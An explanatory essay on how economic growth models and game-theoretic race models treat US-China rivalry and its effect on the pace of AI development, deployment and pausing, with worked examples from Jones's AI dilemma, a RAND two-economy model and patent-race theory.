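# Economic growth models and the effect of rivalry between states on the pace of AI deployment

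## The question and the terms it needs

An economic growth model is a set of equations that relates an economy's output to its capital, labour and technology. Economists use such models to estimate how much artificial intelligence (AI) could add to output, and how soon. A race model, which comes from game theory and the economics of patents, describes what each party will do when another may get to a technology first. Most growth models of AI contain a single economy, or a single planner who decides for everyone, so the pace they predict does not depend on rivalry between states. Economists, strategists and AI developers disagree about whether that rivalry, above all between the United States and China, speeds AI up or slows it down, and whether it makes either side less willing to pause.

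The simplest growth calculations leave out rivalry between states. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an Oxford researcher's column in The Korea Times, supposes that AI doubles productivity in manufacturing, law and banking. Those sectors make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, so total output rises by about 20 percent. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects much larger gains, with annual US growth of 10 to 15 percent, compared with about 2 percent now. The disagreement is about how much of the economy AI can reach, and it does not depend on what China does.

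A rival can change the best pace of deployment even when the technology stays the same. Suppose a country would gain 20 a year from some AI system, and a year of further safety work would lower the expected loss from accidents by 30. Without a rival, the country waits, because it gives up 20 and saves 30. Now suppose a rival has an even chance of deploying the system during that year, and the country would lose 40 by coming second. The expected loss from waiting is now 20 plus half of 40, or 40 in total, which exceeds the 30 saved, so the country deploys immediately. The 40 it would lose by coming second is its first-mover advantage, which is what it gains from deploying before the rival, beyond the benefit of having the technology. Deploying early for that reason is called preemption.

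### Three speeds

"Going ahead" can mean development, deployment or diffusion. In Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, a columnist remarks that AI may now solve hard problems in mathematics while the columnist's own bank still lacks a chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer. Development is when a company trains a model that could do this, even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. Deployment is when the company releases the model or the bank uses it on its help line. Diffusion is when other banks follow and such chatbots become ordinary, though the term also covers the spread of know-how from a leader to a follower. The gap between development and diffusion can be wide. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School, in Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), estimates that AI could already automate or assist with 41 percent of work tasks, yet only about a third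 of firms' AI experiments succeed.

Writers on the AI race often treat the three as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines race dynamics as rapidly "developing, deploying, and applying" AI for advantage. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) combine the payoffs from all three into one number in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They list this as a limit of their model, and cite evidence that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models and China more about spreading their use.

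The bundling matters because rivalry can push the speeds in opposite directions. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers a case in which American companies keep building models but delay each release by six months for extra safety tests. Capabilities grow as before, but the bank waits half a year longer for its chatbot and Chinese companies have fewer new models to learn from. Rivalry would have the same effects if it led a company to hold models back for fear of Chinese copying. The gap between what a developer has built and what it has released also affects trust. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a longer gap lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, so the firm is more tempted to break an agreement to go slowly.

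### The argument against pausing

A pause is a complete, temporary stop to capability development by one or more parties. Pacing means advancing more slowly than one could, for instance no faster than safety research. Several heads of American AI companies said in September 2026 that they supported some kind of slowdown, and the most common reply was to cite competition with China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, had earlier said that "every month counts" with a lead of six to nine months, as quoted by 80,000 Hours.

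Spelled out, the reply needs four premises.

1. The rival will continue while the other side pauses.
2. The rival will catch up and overtake.
3. Being overtaken costs more than the risk that the pause avoids.
4. Nobody can check whether the rival is keeping an agreement to pause.

Premises 1 to 3 tell against pausing alone. Premise 4 closes off the alternative, a pause by both.

The evidence on whether China would continue comes from what Chinese officials and companies do now, how states behaved in earlier rivalries, and how people play when researchers put them in a similar position. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the early nuclear arms race, and they quote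 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that American actors created and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. That is some evidence against premise 1, though a country with no such plan could still keep improving its ordinary models while the United States paused. Rendall et al. also concede that the story could become true if it made China feel that it had to race.

Measuring whether a follower can catch up requires distinguishing its lag from its catch-up time. The lag is the time since the leader had the follower's present capability, which is roughly half a year for China's best models. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability if the leader stopped advancing. It may be longer than the lag because followers learn from leaders, and ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream.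 Capability tests, chip counts and estimates of copying all bear on premise 2, as does the theory of patent races, in which a follower who is too far behind may give up.

Premise 3 compares two losses that nobody has observed, so the evidence consists mostly of models and experts' estimates of risk. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a worked example in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 percent. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as disastrous, whether or not China keeps control. A state that puts its own survival first would build, because 10 percent is the lower risk. But the 20 percent is a guess about China's behaviour, and an agreement that lowered it to 5 percent would reverse the decision. Premise 3 therefore depends on premises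 1 and 4. Katzke and Futerman add that the belief that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage makes second place unbearable, but also gives the other side a reason to attack before the project is complete.

Checking an agreement is partly an engineering problem and partly a question about the record of arms control. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful that compliance can be checked, because training the most advanced systems now takes data centres too large to hide. They acknowledge that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less hardware. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to have roughly this effect in the long run. Arms control has also long faced the problem that an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may see other secrets too. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main obstacle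 to arms control in general.

### How rivalry acts on the pace

A decision to pause is a rare event. Rivalry works on the pace of AI the rest of the time as well, and it can speed AI up in these ways:

- Preemption. Each side builds or releases sooner than it would alone.
- Public money. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, recount.
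- Lighter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects statements from both American parties and finds that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulation.

It can slow AI down in these:

- Export controls. US limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment raised the cost of building AI in China, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).
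- Secrecy. Know-how that companies or governments hide from a rival spreads more slowly to everyone else.
- Split markets. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off, to protect Chinese chipmakers, 80,000 Hours reports.
- Sabotage. A state that dreads a rival's project may attack its data centres or chip plants, with software or with missiles.
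- Fear of a shared disaster. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds cumulative catastrophic risks to a race model and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

Several of these affect only one country. Export controls slow development in China but not in the United States, and they may even help American development if the chips go to American buyers. A claim that rivalry "speeds up AI" is therefore incomplete without saying which country and which speed is meant.

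### Some game theory

Preemption and fear of a shared disaster have opposite effects, and game theory can be used to work out which is stronger. Its basic idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. If everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium, so a game can have more than one.

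Two games recur in writing on AI, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit each. Katzke and Futerman call this game a trust dilemma and illustrate it with the payoffs in the third column below. Changing one payoff from 2 to 12 turns it into a prisoner's dilemma.

| This side | Other side | Payoff to this side, stag hunt | Payoff to this side, prisoner's dilemma |
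|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 2 | 12 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does (12 beats 10, and 1 beats 0), so both race and both end with 1. In the stag hunt, each side prefers to do what it expects the other to do, so joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria. The difficulty is that each side must be confident enough in the other's restraint to hold back. With these numbers, holding back is better once the chance that the other side does so exceeds one in nine. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to exceed one half. Inspectors can therefore be less reliable when both sides have more to gain from restraint.

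Abraham and colleagues derive a condition for whether competition over AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to arrive gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still arrives first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of arriving first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain is larger and a stag hunt when *c* is larger. With *A* at 100, *B* at 40 and *x* at 0.3, the gain is 12, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 5 and a stag hunt if *c* is 20. Even when *c* is 20, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, because in this model both countries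 lose all of *c* once either accelerates.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to make the race a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A commenter replied that leaders who hope AI will spare them ageing and death may value winning far more than that ratio implies. The threshold therefore depends on what the people in charge want, which can't be worked out by algebra.

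Neither the table nor the formula includes time, so modellers add a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard of 10 percent a year, the chance that AGI has arrived is 10 percent after one year, 19 percent after two and about 65 percent after ten, and the average wait is ten years. If a race doubles the hazard, the average wait falls to five. Many race models have a second hazard, that of catastrophe, which also rises with speed. Part of that danger falls on other countries. A government that counts only its own losses ignores this part, which is called the hazard externality. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even players who fully count their own ruin deploy too early because each ignores the other country's equal loss.

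### Whether there is a finish line

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, doubts that arriving first matters, as the argument so far assumes. In an interview, Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he says there is no finish line and so "no such thing as winning the race". He compares the leading developers to makers of cars that go 300, then 400, then 500 miles an hour. Racing drivers care about the difference, but a car that does 100 is fast enough for everyone else. He argues that AI's effect on the economy as a whole will depend much more on how people use it in their jobs than on which country reached the frontier first. He also thinks it is almost impossible to stop knowledge from spilling over between countries, in either direction.

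Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best system "just may not work". Performance relative to the rival matters most in these areas, so he considers the claim that America cannot slow down because of China partly correct. He also sees it as a "convenient rationalization" from companies that do not want to slow down and politicians who dislike regulation.

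Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials there took up the contrary belief, that whoever reaches AGI first gains a "decisive strategic advantage" and with it lasting dominance. Katzke and Futerman say a military version would require a leap in capability too sudden for others to match and a way to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If AI can provide both, the race has a finish line and Furman is wrong about the case that matters most. If it cannot, a country that loses the lead can win it back, and premise 3 is much harder to defend outside the military and cyber fields.

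## Growth models with and without a rival

In most growth models of AI, the pace of growth depends on how many tasks machines can do, how much the remaining tasks limit total output, how much the economy invests, and how fast research produces new ideas. A rival state could affect all of these.

### One economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones provided the usual treatment of tasks and bottlenecks. In their model, production takes many tasks, and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another. Machines can do some tasks and only people can do the rest, so the human tasks become the bottleneck. Whenever machines take over another task, workers move into the remaining ones, and the bottleneck eases. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek show that output then grows steadily as long as machines take over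 a constant share of the remaining human tasks each year. The growth rate depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one task can stand in for another. At an elasticity of one half, for example, taking over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year gives growth of about 2 percent, close to the long-run American average. Growth of 10 percent would require taking over about 5 percent a year.

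Daron Acemoglu also uses a task-based model but finds modest near-term productivity gains. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how many tasks AI covers, how much they depend on one another, how fast the technology spreads and whether it also speeds up innovation. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, consider a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. They assume a path for AI capabilities and work out its effects on GDP, wages and unemployment. Someone who thinks rivalry speeds up AI could assume a steeper path, but the framework has no mechanism that would produce it.

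Growth can be much faster once machines do everything, including making more machines. A technical note from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gives a formula for this case, in which growth equals the share of output that the economy invests, times the yearly output of a dollar's worth of machines, minus depreciation. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year and machines lose 10 percent of their value each year. An economy that invests 40 percent of its output then grows by 10 percent a year. If fear of a rival pushed investment up to 50 percent, growth would be 15 percent. Rivalry could enter most growth models in this way, as an outside reason for a parameter to change.

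Natural resources limit this kind of growth less than one might expect. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which 5 percent of income goes to land and other resources and the rest goes to machines. Its long-run growth rate is 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with about 1.5 times when a third of income goes to capital, as it does now. If technical progress continued at the same rate, an economy that grows by 2 percent a year today would grow by about 27 percent a year.

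The effect of automating research is much less certain. Ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate for the whole economy that implies automating research alone would raise the long-run rate of technical progress only from a third to a half of the rate of population growth. Progress could still surge before settling at that rate. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and that computing capacity has doubled about every ten months. Software research has also had higher returns than research in general. AI that improved its own software might therefore cause explosive growth, unless it also needed information that only comes from using AI in the real economy.

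*GATE* (2025), a simulation from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines several of these influences and lets users set their own assumptions. Computing power and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which automates tasks, and the simulation calculates how much the economy invests, given the cost of expanding quickly. Trammell and Korinek list *GATE* among the models that predict nearly complete automation of research within several years and rapid growth after that. Its three components cover AI development, automation and investment, but it does not include a second state that might reach that point first.

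### Growth against catastrophe

None of these models gives a government that only wants growth a reason to hold AI back. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, adds such a reason by including a chance that AI kills everyone. A planner chooses how many years, *T*, to run an AI that raises consumption at a rate *g* and has a yearly probability *δ* of ending humanity. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that if humanity survives, it enjoys the higher consumption forever.

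Running the AI for another year brings growth of *g* but carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Jones measures what people would lose by dying with *v*, the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. American policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v* starts at about 6. The planner should keep running the AI until *v* rises to *g*/*δ*.

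How fast *v* rises depends on how much people value extra consumption. With logarithmic (log) utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. In that case *v* rises by *g* for every year that the AI runs. Setting *v* + *gT* equal to *g*/*δ* gives

*T* = 1/*δ* − *v*/*g*.

With growth of 10 percent, a yearly risk of 1 percent and *v* at 6, *T* is 100 − 60, or 40 years. The planner accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction over those 40 years, and the survivors consume 55 times as much as before. Jones gets the same figures.

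The answer is sensitive to the assumed risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, *T* is 50 − 60 = −10, so the planner never turns the AI on. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", and both are well within the range of expert opinion.

Stronger risk aversion changes the result as much. Economists measure it with a coefficient that equals 1 for log utility, and many consider 2 or more realistic. At 2 or above, no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing past a ceiling. With a coefficient of 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the planner runs the AI for only 4.5 years, raises consumption by 57 percent and accepts a 4 percent chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 3, the figures are 2.4 years, 27 percent and 2 percent.

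Jones then considers a one-time choice between adopting AI for good and never adopting it. If AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent, a planner with a coefficient of 2 accepts a risk of extinction of up to 4.9 percent. If AI makes consumption infinite overnight, the limit rises only to 7.1 percent, because people are already fairly close to the ceiling. The limit rises much further, to 29 percent, if AI with 10 percent growth also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100. Jones explains that extinction and ordinary mortality are "in the same units", since both take years of life. His calculation treats the extinction of humanity as no worse than the same risk of death for each individual, and he notes that many people would disagree and accept less risk.

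Two states that agree about the danger could still want different speeds. Jones points out that people with low consumption have more to gain from growth and should be more willing to gamble. In the log example, a country with a third of American consumption per person has a *v* of about 4.9, so its best running time is 51 years, compared with 40 for the United States. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, it would run the AI for about a year, while the United States would not run it at all.

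### The same calculation for two countries

Jones models one planner with no rival, but his equations can show what happens when two governments decide separately. In this illustration, which is not from his paper, two identical countries each run the AI and grow by 10 percent a year from their own use of it. Each contributes half a percentage point to a yearly risk of 1 percent that everyone in both countries dies. Each government assumes that its own decision won't change what the other does.

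A government in this position can change only its own half of the risk, so it puts 0.5 percent into the formula and gets a best running time of 200 − 60 = 140 years. If both countries run the AI for that long, the chance of survival is 25 percent. A planner acting for both would count the full 1 percent and stop after 40 years. The whole difference comes from the hazard externality, the risk that each country's AI imposes on the other.

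| Risk aversion | Yearly risk if both run AI | One planner: years of use | One planner: chance of extinction | Two governments: years of use | Two governments: chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 1% | 40 | 33% | 140 | 75% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 4% | 11 | 10% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 2% | 5.7 | 6% |
| 1 (log) | 2% | 0 | 0% | 40 | 55% |
| 2 | 2% | 0 | 0% | 4.5 | 9% |
| 3 | 2% | 0 | 0% | 2.4 | 5% |

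Growth of 10 percent for 140 years would multiply consumption more than a million times, so the first row is not a forecast. The rows with stronger risk aversion are more plausible, and in them the two governments run the AI for about 2.4 times as long as one planner would. The last three rows matter more for the argument about pausing. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, a single planner never turns the AI on, whatever its risk aversion, but two governments that each control half of the same risk both turn it on. This example includes no first-mover advantage, which would add to the effect of rivalry.

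### Waiting, hurrying and paying for safety

So far the yearly risk has been the same whatever the planner does. If waiting makes AI safer, or shows how dangerous it is, it may be best to start slowly. In Jones's summary, Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that for technologies with large benefits and large possible harms, the best date of adoption can be later when some of the harm is irreversible. A country that waits can still adopt the technology later, but it cannot undo irreversible harm. Ruan adds that gradual adoption may be best for society when the harms are uncertain and those who adopt the technology bear only part of them. States, like firms, bear only part of the harm from the technologies they adopt.

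A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends Jones's model to a six-month delay in deployment. It assumes that AI brings growth of 30 percent a year and a yearly risk of 1 percent, and that safety work during the delay lowers the risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most cases the delay does more harm than good, because the benefits of growth arrive later. The delay helps when people still value extra consumption at high incomes and either the planner cares a lot about the future or the risk falls by the larger amount. In the best case it raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent, while the losses are around 0.4 percent. The post also allows for ordinary growth of 2 percent without AI, which Jones's simple model leaves out. In one case this shortens the optimal time to run AI from 37 years to 15, because the economy would still grow without it. None of these cases includes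 the loss from coming second to a rival.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that speed lowers the total risk, and he later developed the argument with Philip Trammell. In the 2020 version, as Jones describes it, the danger rises with consumption and falls with spending on protection. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious risks but too poor to spend enough on reducing them. Faster growth would then shorten the dangerous period. If the risk is 0.5 percent a year until society can afford good protection, the chance of catastrophe is 39 percent if that takes 100 years and 22 percent if it takes 50.

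That arithmetic holds only if the yearly risk stays the same when growth speeds up. If doubling the speed also doubles the yearly risk, the total risk is unchanged, and if it more than doubles the yearly risk, the total rises. A race could easily cause such a rise, since a competitor may cut safety work to save time. The argument therefore supports faster growth under good protection much more than growth that a country achieves by neglecting protection.

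In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates how much spending on AI safety is justified. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In his full model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if the model gives no weight to future generations. He notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent from Covid-19.

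A rival can raise or lower the value of spending on safety research. Research that both countries can use also protects the rival, and a government that ignores this benefit will spend too little. But if most of the danger comes from the rival's AI and the rival does not adopt the research, spending at home buys less safety than Jones's figures suggest.

### RAND's model of two economies

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models growth in two economies, a leader and a follower, which both have AGI that can replace human labour completely. Sytsma asks whether the leader's head start fades or reinforces itself. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its head start reinforces itself, so that the follower can no longer restore the balance through its own policies.

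The model follows several gaps between the leader and the follower:

- Technology: how good each side's AI is.
- Deployment: how widely each side uses AI in production, which includes diffusion.
- Hardware: how many chips, data centres and other facilities each side has to run AI on.
- Capital: how much other equipment each side has, which matters separately when investment adjusts slowly.

The income gap between the leader and the follower widens as better technology leads to wider use, wider use generates experience that improves the technology, and higher income pays for more hardware. It narrows as the follower acquires the leader's know-how and builds its own data centres. The leader slows down when it wants to use more AI than its hardware can support.

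If hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, two equations decide the outcome:

change in technology gap = *p* × technology gap + *q* × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = *r* × technology gap − *s* × deployment gap

Here *q* is the strength of learning from use, *r* is the effect of better technology on use, and *s* is the rate at which a deployment gap closes by itself. The sign of *p* matters most. If *p* is negative, know-how spreads to the follower faster than the leader can build on it. At −0.14, for example, a technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. If *p* is positive, the leader's better AI helps it improve AI faster, which is the mechanism of an "intelligence explosion".

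The gaps widen without limit whenever *p* is positive. They can also widen when *p* is negative, if *q* × *r* is larger than *s* times the size of *p*. In one of Sytsma's examples, *p* is −0.2, *s* is 0.2, and *q* and *r* are both 0.9. The first product is then 0.81 and the second is 0.04, so the lead grows even though know-how spreads quickly. In another example, which represents an AI industry whose progress has stalled, the first product is 0.005 and the second is 0.0625, so the two sides return to parity. Scarce hardware often limits a lead, but scarcity can help a leader that keeps spending its extra income on data centres, because the poorer follower cannot match the spending.

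Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted between 3 and 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity.

| Head start | Investment | Gaps close | Gaps widen, income gap below 100-fold after 20 years | Income gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
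| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The leader's and follower's incomes diverge in about four fifths of the simulations and converge in the rest, regardless of the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly makes the eventual gap larger. In half of all simulations, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the other diverging cases, the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

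The four fifths depends on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters, so it would be a mistake to read it as a probability. Sytsma draws *p* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62 percent of the draws are positive, and those diverge by construction. Among the remaining draws, where AI does not accelerate its own progress, somewhat more than half converge. The upper limit of 0.50 combines guesses that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. Sytsma says that *q* and *r* have no empirical precedent. An economist who gave more weight to diffusion could use the same equations and find that most leads fade.

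The extreme outcomes depend even more on *p*. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive *p*. Another 80 reached it because the leader reinvested its income in hardware, and only 2 reached it through learning from use alone. The gap took about ten years on average to reach with a positive *p*, and longer by the other routes.

Sytsma also simulates a follower that tries to stop the leader once the leader is five times as rich. The most effective package combines controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. Where *p* is negative, this package prevents a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases that would otherwise reach one. Where *p* is positive, it does so in only 12 percent, and the average delay in the rest is little more than a year. Acting earlier raises that share to about 25 percent. Keeping the leader's AI out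 of other countries' markets, through technical standards and procurement rules, is much less effective whether *p* is negative or positive. A follower that expects an intelligence explosion therefore has a reason to act before it can be sure one has begun, which is dangerous if acting means sabotage.

Several of the assumptions favour lasting dominance. Sytsma keeps the strength of catch-up constant, and acknowledges that if it grew with the gap, some leads that widen forever in the model would instead level off at a large size. The two sides do not trade, so the model leaves out what each would lose if technology markets split. Most importantly for the argument about pausing, Sytsma assumes that AGI stays under control and that nobody misuses it. Moving faster therefore adds no danger in the model, so it cannot show whether a lead is worth the risk of getting it.

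The two sides in the model save and reinvest at fixed rates, so neither speeds up because the other is close behind. The model therefore shows the consequences of being ahead, which a government might consider when choosing its speed, but it does not predict which speed the government would choose.

### What being first is worth

If gaps close by themselves, a head start brings a few years of higher relative income, and Furman is right that there is no finish line. If gaps widen, a lead of any size eventually becomes large, so who arrives first matters more than by how many months. A leader that then pauses for less than the follower's catch-up time stays ahead, and its advantage shrinks for a while before growing again. A longer pause would give the whole advantage to the other side.

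A 100-fold income gap would also make restraint harder in the game that Abraham and colleagues describe. In the earlier example, a country gained 12 by accelerating alone. If arriving second is worth 1 instead of 40, the gain rises to 19.8, and the added danger must lower each country's payoff by at least that much before the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma.

That calculation assumes that a hundred times the income is a hundred times as valuable, but in Jones's model it is worth far less than that. With a risk aversion of 2, an American's yearly wellbeing today is 6 on a scale where death is 0, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. A country that comes second can still get most of that gain, provided that it also gets AI and grows, because it can be a hundred times poorer than the leader and still be much richer than it is now.

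At that level of risk aversion, higher consumption is a weak reason to accept much danger to be first. The stronger reason is fear of what a far richer rival could do with its money, such as build an army the follower could not match. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to political or military dominance, which depends on institutions, deterrence and the choices of the states involved.

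## The theory of patent races and of races to adopt

Since the late 1970s, economists have studied how competitors change their effort because a rival is close, a reaction that Sytsma's model leaves out. Most of their models are about firms competing for a patent, which gives the first inventor the sole right to an invention. In these models only the prize is at stake, so racing can waste money but doesn't endanger anyone.

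### Buying a chance of success

In Loury's (1979) *Market Structure and Innovation*, a firm's research spending sets its hazard rate, the rate at which it is likely to succeed if it hasn't already. The firms' hazard rates add up, so a second firm with the same rate as the first halves the average wait for a success. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the combined rate, so a firm with a hazard rate of 15 percent would beat one with a rate of 5 percent three times out of four.

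That calculation holds each firm's effort fixed, but a firm may spend more or less once it has a rival. Loury assumes that it pays the whole cost at the start. Its expected profit is then

*Vh*/(*a* + *r* + *h*) − *x*,

where *V* is the prize, *x* the firm's spending, *h* the hazard that *x* buys, *a* the combined hazard of its rivals and *r* the interest rate. Among identical firms, each new rival makes the prize less likely while the bill stays the same, so each firm spends less.

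Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, assume instead that the firm pays *x* every year until somebody wins. Leaving aside any fixed cost of entry, its expected profit becomes

(*Vh* − *x*)/(*a* + *r* + *h*),

and the answer reverses. A firm that wins today gets the prize but gives up its place in a race that it might have won later. Rivals make that place worth less, so winning today matters more and the firm spends more.

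The table applies both formulas to an invented case. The prize is 100, the interest rate is 10 percent, and doubling a hazard quadruples its cost. Costs are such that a lone firm chooses a hazard of 10 percent either way.

| Firms | Cost at the start: hazard per firm | Cost at the start: average wait | Running cost: hazard per firm | Running cost: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 years | 10% | 10 years |
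| 2 | 9.4% | 5.3 years | 11.8% | 4.2 years |
| 3 | 8.5% | 3.9 years | 12.7% | 2.6 years |

More firms bring the first success forward whether they pay for research upfront or as they go, but the type of cost changes how hard each firm works. AI development has both kinds, since a data centre is mostly an upfront cost and researchers' salaries are ongoing. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, puts an influential 1980 model by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in the same class as Loury's.

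Loury's result has an exception for unequal firms. A firm whose own hazard rate exceeds its rivals' combined hazard rate plus the interest rate spends more when rivalry increases slightly. A dominant developer might therefore speed up when a weak challenger appears, even if it has to pay for its research at the start.

Both models also produce too much research, because each firm ignores that its success ends the other's chance. If the two firms that pay at the start could coordinate, they would slow down purely to save money, each choosing a hazard of about 7 percent and waiting about seven years.

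### Being ahead

In these models, a firm that has searched for nine years without success is no more likely to succeed next year than one that started yesterday. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that no firm can therefore get ahead, so the models hardly describe a race. They instead let that chance rise with a firm's experience, and assume the project is profitable for one firm but not for two that both carry on to the end.

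A head start of a single day is then enough to drive the other firm out. The leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and from then on it will never quit. The follower, with slightly less experience, would lose money by staying. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the outset, even though it could have won the patent by luck. The leader continues at the pace of a firm with no rival.

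Leapfrogging weakens this result. If research has two stages, a follower that gets lucky in the first can become the favourite, and competing may be profitable for both firms until one of them completes that stage. The follower needs some chance of taking the lead to stay in the race, even if it has a good chance of winning.

Hidden progress can have the same effect. Fudenberg and colleagues describe firms that must complete a fixed number of steps and see each other's progress one period late. In each period a firm can stop, take one step, or take two at more than double the cost. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and chance decides an exact tie. The table shows what happens when the leader has one step to go, the prize is 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20.

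| Follower's distance behind | Leader | Follower | Average steps by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Two steps | Two steps | 4 |
| One step | Two steps 60% of the time, otherwise one | Two steps 24% of the time, otherwise quits | 2.1 |
| Two steps or more | One step | Quits | 1 |

In the middle row, the leader varies between one step and two, as in a bluffing game. If it always took one step, the follower would take two and draw level, and if it always took two, the follower would quit and the extra cost would be wasted. A larger prize makes the leader take two steps more often here and keeps level firms doing so over a longer distance, but it has no effect once the gap is two steps. In that row the follower's effort collapses, which is the discouragement effect, and this slows the leader too.

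When firms can see each other's progress quickly, even a small lead makes the follower drop out of the race. Secrecy therefore prolongs the race. Similarly, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities make an agreement to go slowly harder to sustain.

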